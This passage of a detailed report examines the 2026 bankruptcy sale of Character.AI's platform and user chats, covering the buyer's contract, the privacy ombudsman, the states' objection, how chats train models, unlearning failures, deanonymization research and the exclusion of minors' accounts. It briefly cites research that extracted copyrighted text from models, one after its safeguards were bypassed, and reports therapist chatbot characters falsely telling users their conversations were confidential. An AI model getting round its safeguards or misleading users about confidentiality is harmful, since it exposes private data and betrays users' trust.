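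Like Barnes & Noble in the Borders case, the buyer would lose the data of everyone who ignored a request for consent. It also wants a court finding because, without one, someone could argue a year later that the transfer was invalid and that the data had to be returned or destroyed. Buyers often ask a judge to confirm what they already believe, so the request does not prove that either side doubted the company's reading of its privacy policy.

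Character.AI could cite Judge Walsh's approval of the 23andMe sale, but that buyer acquired a subsidiary that held the data, whereas Smirks and Pangs is buying the data itself. This difference may not matter for chats, because the statutes in the 23andMe case covered genetic data, but it makes the precedent less useful to Character.AI.

The word "further" implies earlier consent. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13. If that is true, the order would transfer data for which the company never had valid consent. A court can decide that a sale needs no new consent, but that decision would not make up for parental consent that was missing in 2023.

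The contract also requires a finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with the platform before closing. This applies the free-and-clear principle to families' claims over past harm, so families could bring those claims only against the estate. Without the finding, a buyer paying $10 million could face a single judgment larger than the price.

The wording leaves unclear whether the new owner would be liable for leaking a chat that took place before closing. For example, a user might have described her depression to a character in 2025, and the new owner might leak that chat in 2027. She would argue that she is suing over the leak, which was the new owner's own conduct, and that seems the better reading. The owner could reply that her claim still arises from a past interaction. A sentence in the sale order making the buyer responsible for whatever it does with old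 chats would settle this in advance.

The contract does not commit the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to any privacy or safety rules after closing. The buyer does not promise to follow Character.AI's existing privacy policy, although an equivalent promise was the central condition of the Toysmart settlement 26 years earlier. Character.AI told the court in October that it did not share the content of chats for advertising. Smirks and Pangs is also acquiring the advertising accounts, and the contract does not require it to keep withholding that content.

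The court order that the contract requires must also impose no obligations on the buyer without its agreement. The judge is not a party to the contract and can sign any order the law allows. But if he adds a duty the buyer has not agreed to, the buyer can refuse to close, and the company might be left without a sale. In practice, the clause lets Smirks and Pangs reject new conditions unless the price suits it.

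A buyer has an obvious commercial reason to avoid limits on how it can use data it is paying for. It may also have expected to negotiate. The states had published their demands a month earlier, and any concession in the contract would have left the buyer less to offer them later. In the 23andMe case, TTAM agreed to yearly audits and permanent deletion rights only after its bid. The absence of privacy duties on 16 November was therefore a starting position and did not show how the buyer would treat users. But if the states and the ombudsman had obtained nothing more, users would have been protected only by the general law.

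The buyer owed a deposit of $1 million by 18 November and has until 31 December to close. The deposit is a tenth of the cash price, which makes it costly to walk away without a valid reason. The template had set the exit date at 17 December. If Judge Shannon approves the sale on 8 December, the usual 14-day delay, which gives opponents time to appeal, ends on 22 December. With the later deadline, the sale could close on time even if he refuses to shorten that delay. Users would also have longer to delete their accounts or export their chats, if someone tells them about the sale.

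### From encouragement to an order

On 30 October the judge urged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By 18 November he had ordered the appointment. Bot Mutiny, which has followed the case closely, had still not seen the order on 2 December, so it is hard to tell whether the company agreed to the appointment or the judge imposed it.

The U.S. Trustee was the first to demand an ombudsman, and the states then joined that objection. State officials have nevertheless taken the credit. Nguyen, writing for Oregon's Justice Department, reported that the court had acted "at the urging of" the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, and a coalition of other states. Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives a similar account.

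Neither account explains why the judge required an ombudsman in November after only encouraging one in October, when he had heard the same arguments. The likeliest reason is the bid from Smirks and Pangs. On 30 October the only signed deal was Disney's, which excluded user data, and the company could describe a sale of the chats as hypothetical. Two weeks later it had a named buyer and a schedule of assets that included the chats. It had already told the court that it would consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances", and it would have struggled to argue that these circumstances did not qualify.

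The company also had its own reasons to give way. If the law turned out to require an ombudsman for the sale and nobody had appointed one by 26 November, the court could not have approved the sale at the hearing then set for 3 December. Agreeing to a short review would remove that risk with little inconvenience. It would also protect the buyer somewhat, because an order that followed independent advice would be harder to challenge on appeal.

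### Lucy Thomson's appointment and her task

The U.S. Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, who had reviewed the Celsius sale, as ombudsman. Jones's list of court filings dates the notice of her appointment to 18 November. Oregon's press release of the same day spells her name "Thompson".

Thomson is one of the most experienced people in this small field. When the court in the Celsius case approved her in October 2022, she had served as ombudsman in 25 federal bankruptcy cases since 2008 and evaluated more than 250 million consumer records, according to The Block's *Court approves officer for customer privacy in potential Celsius sale* (2022). Those figures come from her LinkedIn page. Bradley's seven busiest ombudsmen averaged about 13 cases each, so even if her count is generous, she would still have handled far more cases than most of her colleagues.

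Thomson's Celsius report went beyond the standard conditions, even though anyone who depends on repeat appointments has a reason to avoid controversy. One of its proposals, to leave certain inactive accounts out of the sale, would also suit the Character.AI sale, because the company keeps the chats of people who stopped using it years ago.

According to Oregon's release, her review covers the sale of accounts, chats and other sensitive information, as well as "AI-related assets and platform operations". This is broader than the Bankruptcy Code's sale rule, which protects only PII. Chat data is within her remit whether or not it counts as PII, so that dispute matters less, at least for her work. "AI-related assets" would let her examine the models as well as the stored conversations. "Platform operations" could include age checks and restrictions on minors, issues that would not arise in the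 sale of a furniture retailer.

The ombudsman has a wide remit but no power to decide. FindLaw's version of Section 332 requires her to inform the court but does not mention written reports, which she must file in this case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the North Carolina attorney general's statement, she will do so before any assets are sold, and the reports will identify privacy problems and propose protections. To be useful, they must reach the judge before he rules on the sale, which may be weeks before the assets change hands at closing.

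Thomson had only 15 days, including Thanksgiving, from 18 November to the hearing then set for 3 December. The statutory minimum is seven days, but Richards had about six weeks in the 23andMe case. Thomson had spent some 230 hours on Celsius over about eight months, and to match that before 3 December she would have had to work more than 15 hours a day. The postponement to 7 December gave her four more days.

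The chat data is also harder to review than a customer list. An ombudsman can tell what a shop's database contains from column names such as "address" and "date of purchase", but a column called "chat" could hold anything from a joke to an account of abuse. Nobody could read more than a tiny sample of the conversations from 21 million accounts, so the ombudsman would probably have to rely on the company's descriptions of its data and on its filters for sensitive content. The company was losing staff to Disney at the time, so some of the people who could have answered her questions may already have left.

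Because a bidder was chosen early, she could read the contract and question Smirks and Pangs almost two weeks before the auction. If an unknown rival had won on 1 December, she would have had only two days to examine it under the schedule then in force.

The contract also limited what Thomson's advice was likely to achieve. Smirks and Pangs had signed it two days before the notice of her appointment, and had made the purchase conditional on an order that imposed no new consent requirement and no duties the buyer had not accepted. Those conditions did not bind Thomson or the judge, but if she recommended opt-in consent, the judge would have to weigh it against the risk of losing the buyer, as Walsh had done with TTAM. She could avoid this by persuading Smirks and Pangs to accept protections before the hearing, though the buyer would be more likely to accept those that cost it least.

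## The states' objection and the models trained on chats, November 2026

Two days after Lucy Thomson's appointment, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked Judge Shannon to refuse the sale Thomson was reviewing. Jones dates their objection to Friday 20 November. Duncan (2026) announced it for Oregon on Monday 23 November in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, and other offices followed on 24 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives the Monday as the filing date, perhaps because the publicity began then.

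The coalition had changed since October. Florida signed this time, Texas still did not, and Massachusetts was missing from the list.

### What the states objected to

The states asked the judge to reject the sale terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and deny its $350,000 fee. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include conditions that protect users. On 24 November, the day most of the states publicized the objection, the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, Constantin reported. The approval did not settle whether Smirks and Pangs or anyone else could buy the data.

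The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the sale includes more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, are registered to minors. These totals appear to come from the company's records. According to Bot Mutiny, the states had taken a figure of 21.6 million in October from Kentucky's lawsuit, which cited those records.

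The states' main complaint was that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data or opt out. The contract does not require any of this, but the law in some states requires at least part of it. Since 2025, for instance, California has required a company that takes over another's business to respect the opt-outs customers gave the seller. Users in states without a general privacy law have less legal protection, so a privacy term in the sale order would matter most for them.

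The states also warned that the buyer could resell the chats, or let an affiliate or a later owner have them, without having to notify anyone. A change of owner is the hardest of these to police. Smirks and Pangs was created for this purchase, so its investors could sell the company itself and leave the chats on the same servers under the same legal owner. Judge Walsh reasoned in the 23andMe case that selling a company that holds data is not the same as transferring the data. On that reasoning, a law that requires consent for transfers might not apply to a sale of Smirks and Pangs, and a condition that covered only sales of data would not cover it either.

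Each chat comes with the user's profile, IP address and, for users whom Character.AI had flagged, an internal risk score. The states' releases don't explain what the scores measure. If they reflect signs of self-harm or abuse, an advertiser or data broker could sort users by the most sensitive part of their conversations without reading the chats. But a new operator might need the scores to notice a user in crisis, so requiring their deletion could make the service more dangerous.

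Other objections concerned secrecy. The company had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal exposure that the judge, the states and users had not seen. Sellers normally do this under confidentiality agreements, but here it left the buyer knowing more about the risks to users than the judge who had to approve the sale. On 19 November the company had also asked to keep the buyer's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It soon had to name the sponsor, Octave Advisors, but the contract still allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The only employee the contract required the buyer to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the two sides had no ties.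 The job offer doesn't prove an earlier connection, but it gives the lawyer a personal interest in this buyer.

### The laws the states relied on

Hong quotes the objection as saying that "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information", especially chats that minors wrote or that contain sensitive data. The 2005 bankruptcy rule requires anyone who opposes a sale as unlawful to make this showing. The states cited several kinds of law, some of which fit the facts better than others.

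The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal statute that the FTC had used against Toysmart, requires a parent's verified permission before a company collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. Under a tighter FTC rule that companies have had to follow since April 2026, they must also get separate permission before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC has said that disclosure for training AI does not meet that exception. The act is the states' best law, but it applies only to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. The published total of 2.1 million accounts includes teenagers up to 17, whom the act does not protect.

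State privacy laws cover older users. According to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private*, which carries Connecticut's announcement, these laws limit sales of personal information unless people understand which categories a company could sell and have a chance to refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) notes that the laws the states cited include the California Consumer Privacy Act. That act has the exception for business transfers described earlier. Smirks and Pangs seems to qualify because it is buying the whole platform, but the exception would be harder to use if the buyer closed the service and kept the archive.

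The states also relied on their laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The last three words probably came from privacy statutes, which often define a sale as an exchange for money or something else of value. A company that lets advertisers collect data without paying for it directly can use the phrase to deny selling data for money without denying other exchanges. The wording hurts Character.AI here because $10 million in cash is plainly monetary consideration. The company could still cite its business-transfer clause, but an ordinary user who read only the promise would have had no reason to expect that exception.

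The last group of laws regulates chatbots themselves. According to the states, California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The buyer has until 31 December to close the purchase, so it would run the service under these laws almost from its first day. National Law Review explains that California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to follow safety procedures when users express thoughts of self-harm, is already in force, so the California law due in January must be an addition to it. These laws help next year's users but offer little to someone who left in 2024. A buyer that wanted only the chats could avoid the laws by switching the chatbots off.

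Bankruptcy does not by itself cancel any of these duties. In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), Judge Walsh held this about state limits on transferring data. He also addressed an objection under section 959(b) of the federal judicial code, which requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to state law. That section is easier to apply to a chatbot that is still running than to a one-time sale.

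### How a chat becomes part of a model

The states' announcements ask the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of the sale. Jones reports that the objection also asks Judge Shannon to exclude the models trained on that data. The Consumer Federation of America had raised the issue eight days earlier, in a letter to the judge of 12 November. Its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, argued that Character.AI's language models had absorbed what users wrote. He added that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement", meaning the destruction of models built with improperly obtained data.

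The letter, which Rijo describes in detail, was not a formal objection. It cited no section of the Bankruptcy Code and asked for no particular order. Winters pointed out that the stored data includes any voice recordings, photos and videos that users uploaded. He also enclosed a January 2026 report for which a researcher had tested the platform's five most used therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential. Five is a small sample, but these were the most popular characters of their kind, so the result is better evidence of what many users were told than the isolated exchanges the states had quoted.

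Character.AI acknowledges in a disclosure about its training data that it uses people's interactions to train its models, and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. It has published little about the details. Developers of chatbots generally proceed as follows:

1. They copy stored conversations into a training set, and use software to remove some names, phone numbers and unwanted content.
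2. They cut each conversation into examples. An example consists of some text and the words that came next.
3. A program shows the model the first part and has it assign a probability to each possible next word.
4. The program compares the prediction with the word that really followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the real word becomes slightly more likely.
5. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, then saves the weights as a file.

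Suppose Maya Jones, the imaginary user from earlier, wrote, "I haven't slept since the divorce." If the model gave "divorce" a probability of 2%, its error, which programmers call the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of 0.02, or about 3.9. Calculus tells the program how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

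new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

If later steps raise the probability of "divorce" to 5%, the loss falls to about 3.0. The model now assigns that word a slightly higher probability in similar sentences, whoever writes them.

Some developers calculate the loss only on the chatbot's replies and use the person's messages as context. Maya's words then have less influence, although a reply such as "I'm sorry about your divorce" would still train the model on what she disclosed. Developers can also train on users' choices. If a service lets people ask for another reply or rate the one they got, each choice shows which answer they preferred, and a second round of training makes such answers more common. A model might learn from Maya how to keep a lonely person talking in this way, even if it could not repeat any of her chats.

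If Maya later deletes her account, the company can erase her chats from its database. The model's weights stay the same, because training adjusted each one using all the examples together, and no part of the file is labeled as hers. Retraining from the start without her chats would remove their influence, but this is expensive for a large model. A cheaper method, called unlearning, adjusts the finished model to remove chosen material, but it does not yet work reliably. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several versions in a 2025 conference paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning with methods designed to keep the models useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the material the researchers had tried to remove. When the researchers stored the same models with less precise numbers, a routine way to save memory, the share rose to 83%, which showed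 that unlearning had suppressed the material rather than erased it.

### How much a model can repeat

A language model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, based on training hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. If that ratio held for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. If each of the 21 million US accounts contained 50 pages of plain text, the archive would come to roughly 2,100 gigabytes. Even allowing for compression, such a model could not store most of the chats word for word.

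How much of a famous text can be recovered from a commercial model varies widely. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues prompted four models with the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, in near-verbatim passages and without bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

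These results are weak evidence about ordinary chats, because repetition is one of the main causes of memorization. A popular novel appears in many copies and quotations across the internet, whereas a private conversation usually appears once. In a more relevant experiment from 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 contained memorized training text. That text included names, phone numbers and pieces of online chat, some of which appeared in only one document.

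So the chance of recovering any particular user's conversation is probably small, but it matters with this many accounts. If the models had memorized a damaging passage from only one US account in 100,000, about 210 people would be affected. The buyer would also own the weights and could search them without a public chatbot's limits.

A direct test would be more useful to the court than an estimate from other companies' models. Someone with access could feed the first half of known children's chats to each Character.AI model and measure how often it supplied the second half. The same test on similar chats that were never used in training would show how often the model could guess the second half. Thomson's task includes "AI-related assets", so she could ask for such a test. Finding little memorization would ease concerns about leaks, but it would not address the separate complaint that the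 company had no right to use the chats.

### Identifying people when their names are gone

A buyer that keeps the platform running needs to know which chats belong to which user. A later buyer might want only the text, and the owner might offer to remove names and email addresses before selling it. Recent experiments suggest that many people would still be identifiable.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models could match people across datasets where they appeared under different identities, such as posts on the technology forum Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles. A language model first extracted clues from each person's text, such as a job or a city. A search program then found likely matches, and the language model compared the best candidates and decided whether to accept one. In the most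 successful setting, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

If 1,000 people in an archive had a matching profile elsewhere, the system would correctly identify about 680 of them and name the wrong person about 75 times. Chats might be harder to match than forum posts because so much of the text is invented, or easier because people tell a chatbot things they would never post. A false match could also link a real person to a crime invented in a chat.

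In January 2026, Li tested a dataset closer to a chat archive. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews its chatbot conducted with professionals, including scientists, after removing identifying details. Using commercially available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published research, and in some cases to one person. Scientists leave an unusually clear public record, so the rate for teenagers would probably be lower. Still, the experiment shows that even after a careful company removes the obvious details, a stranger with ordinary tools can sometimes identify the person interviewed.

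A buyer might not need names in any case, because an advertiser could act on an inferred illness or debt without knowing who had it. Staab, Vero and colleagues reported in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess matched the human labels about 85% of the time.

This evidence also matters under the Bankruptcy Code, whose test for PII is whether disclosure "will result in contacting or identifying" someone. One sentence about a divorce still would not meet that test, but a year of conversation might, now that software can search all of it for clues. A seller could still argue that deleting names and email addresses first takes the chats outside the definition. A sale order that required only the removal of names would therefore protect users less than one that required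 an independent attempt to identify them, like the assessment Google accepted for Spirit Airlines' messages.

### Kentucky's claim about children's disclosures

To justify excluding a model, the states need a reason to think its training was unlawful, and Kentucky has made the most specific allegation. The state sued in Franklin Circuit Court on 8 January 2026, nine months before the bankruptcy (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Besides the lack of parental consent, it alleges that Character.AI used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and hid that it did so. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the complaint accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

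The word "retroactively" matters because even a user who accepted some use of her chats may not have agreed to a purpose the company chose afterwards. The complaint was also the state's first under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, according to JD Supra's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. That act had been in force for only a week, so Kentucky has to rely largely on its older consumer protection law to challenge earlier training.

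The company told users little about how it built its models. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* quotes its description of models "trained from the ground up with conversation in mind", which leaves out whose conversations it used. Its later training disclosure is more direct. Much of Kentucky's concealment claim could depend on when the company made such statements, because a disclosure published in 2026 could not have informed a child chatting in 2023.

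### Orders to destroy models

The states cited two cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models along with the data. The first was against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The FTC relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the ban on deceptive practices it had used against Toysmart. Everalbum agreed to an order requiring it to delete the photos and face data concerned, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

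The second case, in 2022, involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that they collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, in breach of the children's privacy act. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy the data and any models or algorithms built with it. This case is the closer precedent for Character.AI because Kentucky accuses it of the same failure to obtain parents' consent.

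Both orders were settlements that the companies accepted after an investigation, so no judge had to rule on a contested claim that unlawful data collection justified destroying a model. The FTC issued the Everalbum order itself, and a federal court entered the one against WW and Kurbo with both sides' consent. The orders show what a regulator can obtain and support an argument about what is fair, but they do not bind a bankruptcy judge.

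Judge Shannon has to decide whether to approve a sale, and he can refuse, exclude an asset or attach conditions. Bankruptcy judges can also issue orders needed to carry out the Bankruptcy Code, but this doesn't give them a general power to punish past violations of privacy law. A finding that Character.AI trained its models illegally would normally require a lawsuit with evidence from both sides, which he could hardly try within a week of a sale hearing.

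Excluding a model from the sale would also do less than destroying it, because the bankrupt company would still have the file. Somebody would have to pay to guard it, seek the court's permission to delete it or try to sell it later. A complete order would need to specify what happens to every copy, including backups. It could not easily reach copies outside the company, and Google took a licence to Character.AI's technology in 2024.

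Regulators could combine the two procedures. In December 2023, the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete images and the models built from them. Because Rite Aid was in Chapter 11, the bankruptcy court also had to approve the settlement. The FTC or Kentucky could in principle reach a similar agreement with Character.AI and present it to Judge Shannon, who would then be approving a regulator's remedy instead of devising one himself.

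### Users in Europe

European law addresses this situation more directly than American law. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in an opinion that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data from it, whether by examining the model or by asking it questions.

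The Board then considered models that a company had built by processing data unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data and another company takes it over, that company should first check whether the training was lawful. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks, and Smirks and Pangs would be buying models trained on people's intimate conversations. If the model is anonymous, however, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Whether European data law applies to the models could therefore depend on the results of the extraction tests described above.

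As Jones notes, the Board identified deleting a model as one possible remedy. National regulators can also fine a company, restrict what it does with the data, or order it to delete part of a dataset. Their response must be proportionate to the violation. The opinion guides those regulators but does not bind a court in Delaware.

An American sale order would not remove the right of users in France or Ireland to ask the new owner for a copy of their data or for its deletion, or to complain to their national regulator. The regulation applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, but enforcing it could be difficult if the new owner had no office or money there. Users in the United Kingdom have similar rights under British law, but their own regulator would decide what to do and would not be bound by the Board.

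### The case for selling the models

No court has found that Character.AI trained its models unlawfully. Kentucky has made allegations, the families' cases ended in settlements, and the FTC's orders concerned other companies. If a judge could strip a bankrupt company of its models over an unproven claim, any regulator with a complaint could destroy much of a company's value before trial. The company also has a respectable defense for its use of adults' chats, because its terms allowed it to use chats for many purposes, as even the Consumer Federation of America had acknowledged.

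The practical argument for including the models in the sale is that a buyer without working models would have nothing to offer users on its first day. If the buyer walked away, the service might close, and people attached to its characters would lose them. Creditors would also lose money. At the company's August rate of loss, a month's delay would have cost nearly as much as the original $10 million bid. Kentucky and Pennsylvania were creditors themselves, so the protections they requested could reduce their own recovery. This gives their request some credibility, though other creditors had not agreed to share the cost.

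But the argument depends on the models being hard to replace, and by 2026 that was only partly true, because the company had begun adapting freely available ones. A buyer could download such a model and fine-tune it on data it was entitled to use. The new model would lack some of the style and skill that users' chats had added, and restoring them would take time and computing power, though much less than building a model from nothing. Users' accounts and attachment to their characters may be worth more to a buyer than the models.

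Deciding which models to exclude is harder. Jones wants someone to examine the company's records of each model's training data before any sale. Those records would help with accounts that declared an age under 18, but they would not identify children who gave a false birth date, and the states think there were many of them between 2022 and 2025. A strict reading of a ban on every model trained on a child's chat might therefore cover all the models that learned from users in those years.

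A judge who found the states' concerns serious but unproven could forbid the buyer to train new models on the disputed chats but let it run the existing ones until a fixed date, by which it would have to replace and destroy them. The service would stay open while the buyer trained replacements. The buyer would have to agree to these terms, because its contract lets it reject duties it has not accepted. The price it would ask for agreeing would depend on how much the chats improved the models, which only the company's own tests could show.

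## The auction and the terms put to the court, late November and December 2026

When Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, he required Character.AI to reveal who was behind the bidder. Harrison Dupré reported three days later that the company had named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Faisal, the direct owner is Octave Fund I, a venture fund the firm manages. Bot Mutiny summarizes a 30 November press release in which North Carolina's attorney general still called the buyer's ownership and financing undisclosed.

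### Why the buyer's identity matters

A bankruptcy judge has to know who the buyer is to decide whether it acted in good faith. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, a sale to a good-faith buyer stays valid even if a higher court later reverses the order approving it, unless a court paused the sale during the appeal. Without that protection, a buyer could spend a year rebuilding a business and then lose it. Sale orders are sometimes appealed. In January 2025, for example, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) issued an opinion defending a sale order while an appeal was pending.

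Judges often grant this protection, and a newly created buyer can get it. ElevenFlo, a website that summarizes bankruptcy cases, describes a 2026 order granting it to an acquisition company that the lender of the bankrupt firm Norcold had designated.

The test of good faith mainly concerns whether, during the sale, the buyer committed fraud, took grossly unfair advantage of other bidders, or colluded with them or the seller. In 1986 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in Abbotts Dairies that a bankruptcy judge must decide whether the buyer acted in good faith before approving a sale. One of the court's concerns was that the buyer had offered Abbotts' chief executive a lucrative job. The contract for Character.AI's platform similarly required Smirks and Pangs to hire the company's top lawyer. That doesn't prove collusion, but nobody outside the deal could look for earlier ties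 between the two sides while the buyer's owner was anonymous.

A buyer can pass this test and still protect private conversations poorly. The owner's other businesses matter more to users, since a fund that also held an advertising business would have uses for the chats that another investor might not. The states and the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, can ask about those businesses because they know Octave's name. The name doesn't reveal who invested in the fund. Naming Octave also doesn't make it liable for its new company's debts, since an owner normally isn't.

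### The bids

The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid "of over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Disney won its licence for $20 million, its original offer.

Some press reports give the platform's price as $24.7 million, which is only the cash part of Smirks and Pangs's bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Given the total bid, the non-cash part must be worth more than $7 million.

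The company's announcement does not break down that part, but the opening bid suggests what it may include. In November, Smirks and Pangs offered to take over certain debts, including overdue payments on 55 contracts that Rijo found listed in the filing. The News International now reports 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. If the buyer pays an overdue computing bill, the supplier no longer needs to claim that money from the estate. This helps other creditors only indirectly, whereas cash goes into the pool they share.

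Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder and can buy the platform if the first deal fails to close. It offered $22.5 million in cash plus non-cash consideration, according to Faisal, so the two cash offers were $2.2 million apart.

Together the winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, but Disney paid $7.5 million of its share before the bankruptcy. That leaves $37.2 million to pay debts of more than $50 million and the costs of the case. Creditors are therefore unlikely to recover everything they are owed, and any condition that lowered the price would reduce what they receive.

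Faisal reports that Disney's licence covers code for training models and for safety but no finished models. Disney is also acquiring "certain Company claims", meaning rights to sue, which the announcement doesn't identify. Buyers sometimes acquire claims against themselves or their new employees so that nobody else can bring them later.

### The company's answer to its critics

In the same announcement, Character.AI objected to reports that it was selling its users' data. It said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running. User information would move with the platform so that people could still access their accounts, characters and chat histories.

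The distinction has some merit, and the FTC made a similar one in the Toysmart and RadioShack cases. But the 2005 bankruptcy rule applies even if the business is sold with the data, and the FTC's terms in Toysmart would also have bound the buyer to the old privacy policy. Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" its privacy standards, but this is the seller describing the buyer's intentions. Users could rely on it only if the judge wrote it into the sale order or the buyer put it in its own privacy policy.

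The explanation also doesn't fit everyone whose data is for sale. Uninterrupted access to a chat history helps people who still use the service, but someone who left in 2023 gains little from it. Even if all 12 million monthly users were American and had one account each, about 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would be idle.

A buyer could also run the platform for six months, close it and keep the archive. An order could prevent this by requiring the owner to delete the chats if it shuts the service down.

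### The exclusion of under-18 accounts

Character.AI also announced that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated data", would go to Smirks and Pangs. It is unclear who obtained this substantial concession. The states had asked for it, Thomson may have too, and the buyer had its own reasons to avoid owning children's chats.

The buyer probably lost little from the concession. Minors have had no access to open-ended chat since November 2025, so their accounts were worth less to an operator than adults' accounts. The cash price still rose from $10 million to $24.7 million, which suggests removing minors' accounts did not deter bidders.

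The number of children the exclusion protects depends on how the company decides who is a child. Its oldest evidence is the birth date each user typed in, which is also the basis of the 2.1 million figure Rijo reported. In October 2025 the company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in January 2026 that the company's restrictions still applied only to users who reported being under 18. The announcement of the exclusion doesn't say which evidence the company will use.

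A child who claimed to be 21 and then stopped using the platform in early 2025 would never have gone through the newer age checks. The company has only the false birth date, so by default it would transfer the account to the buyer as an adult's. Nobody has published an estimate of the number of such accounts. If children opened 5% of the roughly 19 million US accounts outside the declared-minor group, that would be about 950,000 accounts. The company could search old chats for signs of age, such as a mention of eighth grade, but it would mistake some adults for children because adults also write about school in role-play.

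Other users gave their real age and have since turned 18. The announcement doesn't say whether "under-18 users" means people who are under 18 now or people who were under 18 when they wrote the chats. The published count of declared minors stops at 13 March 2025. Those who were at least about 16 years and two and a half months old on that date will have turned 18 by 31 December 2026. If the ages in the count were spread evenly from 13 to 17, this group would be 36% of the total, or roughly 750,000 accounts.

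The table shows how the two readings would work if the company relied on its own age records.

| User | Age at closing decides | Age when chatting decides |
|---|---|---|
| Declared as 14 in 2025 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Declared as 15 in 2023, now 18 | Whole account transfers | Chats from before 18 excluded |
| Child who claimed to be 21 | Transfers | Transfers |
| Adult whom the age check took for a minor | Excluded | Excluded |

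The second reading would protect more people, because what a 15-year-old wrote about self-harm is no less private once the writer turns 18. It would also be harder to carry out, since the company would have to divide accounts by date instead of keeping or removing each one whole. Adults whom the age check mistook for minors could lose characters and conversations they wanted to keep unless the company let them prove their age first.

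The phrase "associated data" also needs a definition. A 15-year-old might have created a public character based on herself that thousands of adults then talked to. Character.AI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that archives such policies, lets the company keep a shared character active even after its creator deletes the account. If the character counts as her data, those adults could lose it; otherwise, the buyer would get a description she wrote of herself. There is also nothing in the announcement about the models trained on minors' chats.

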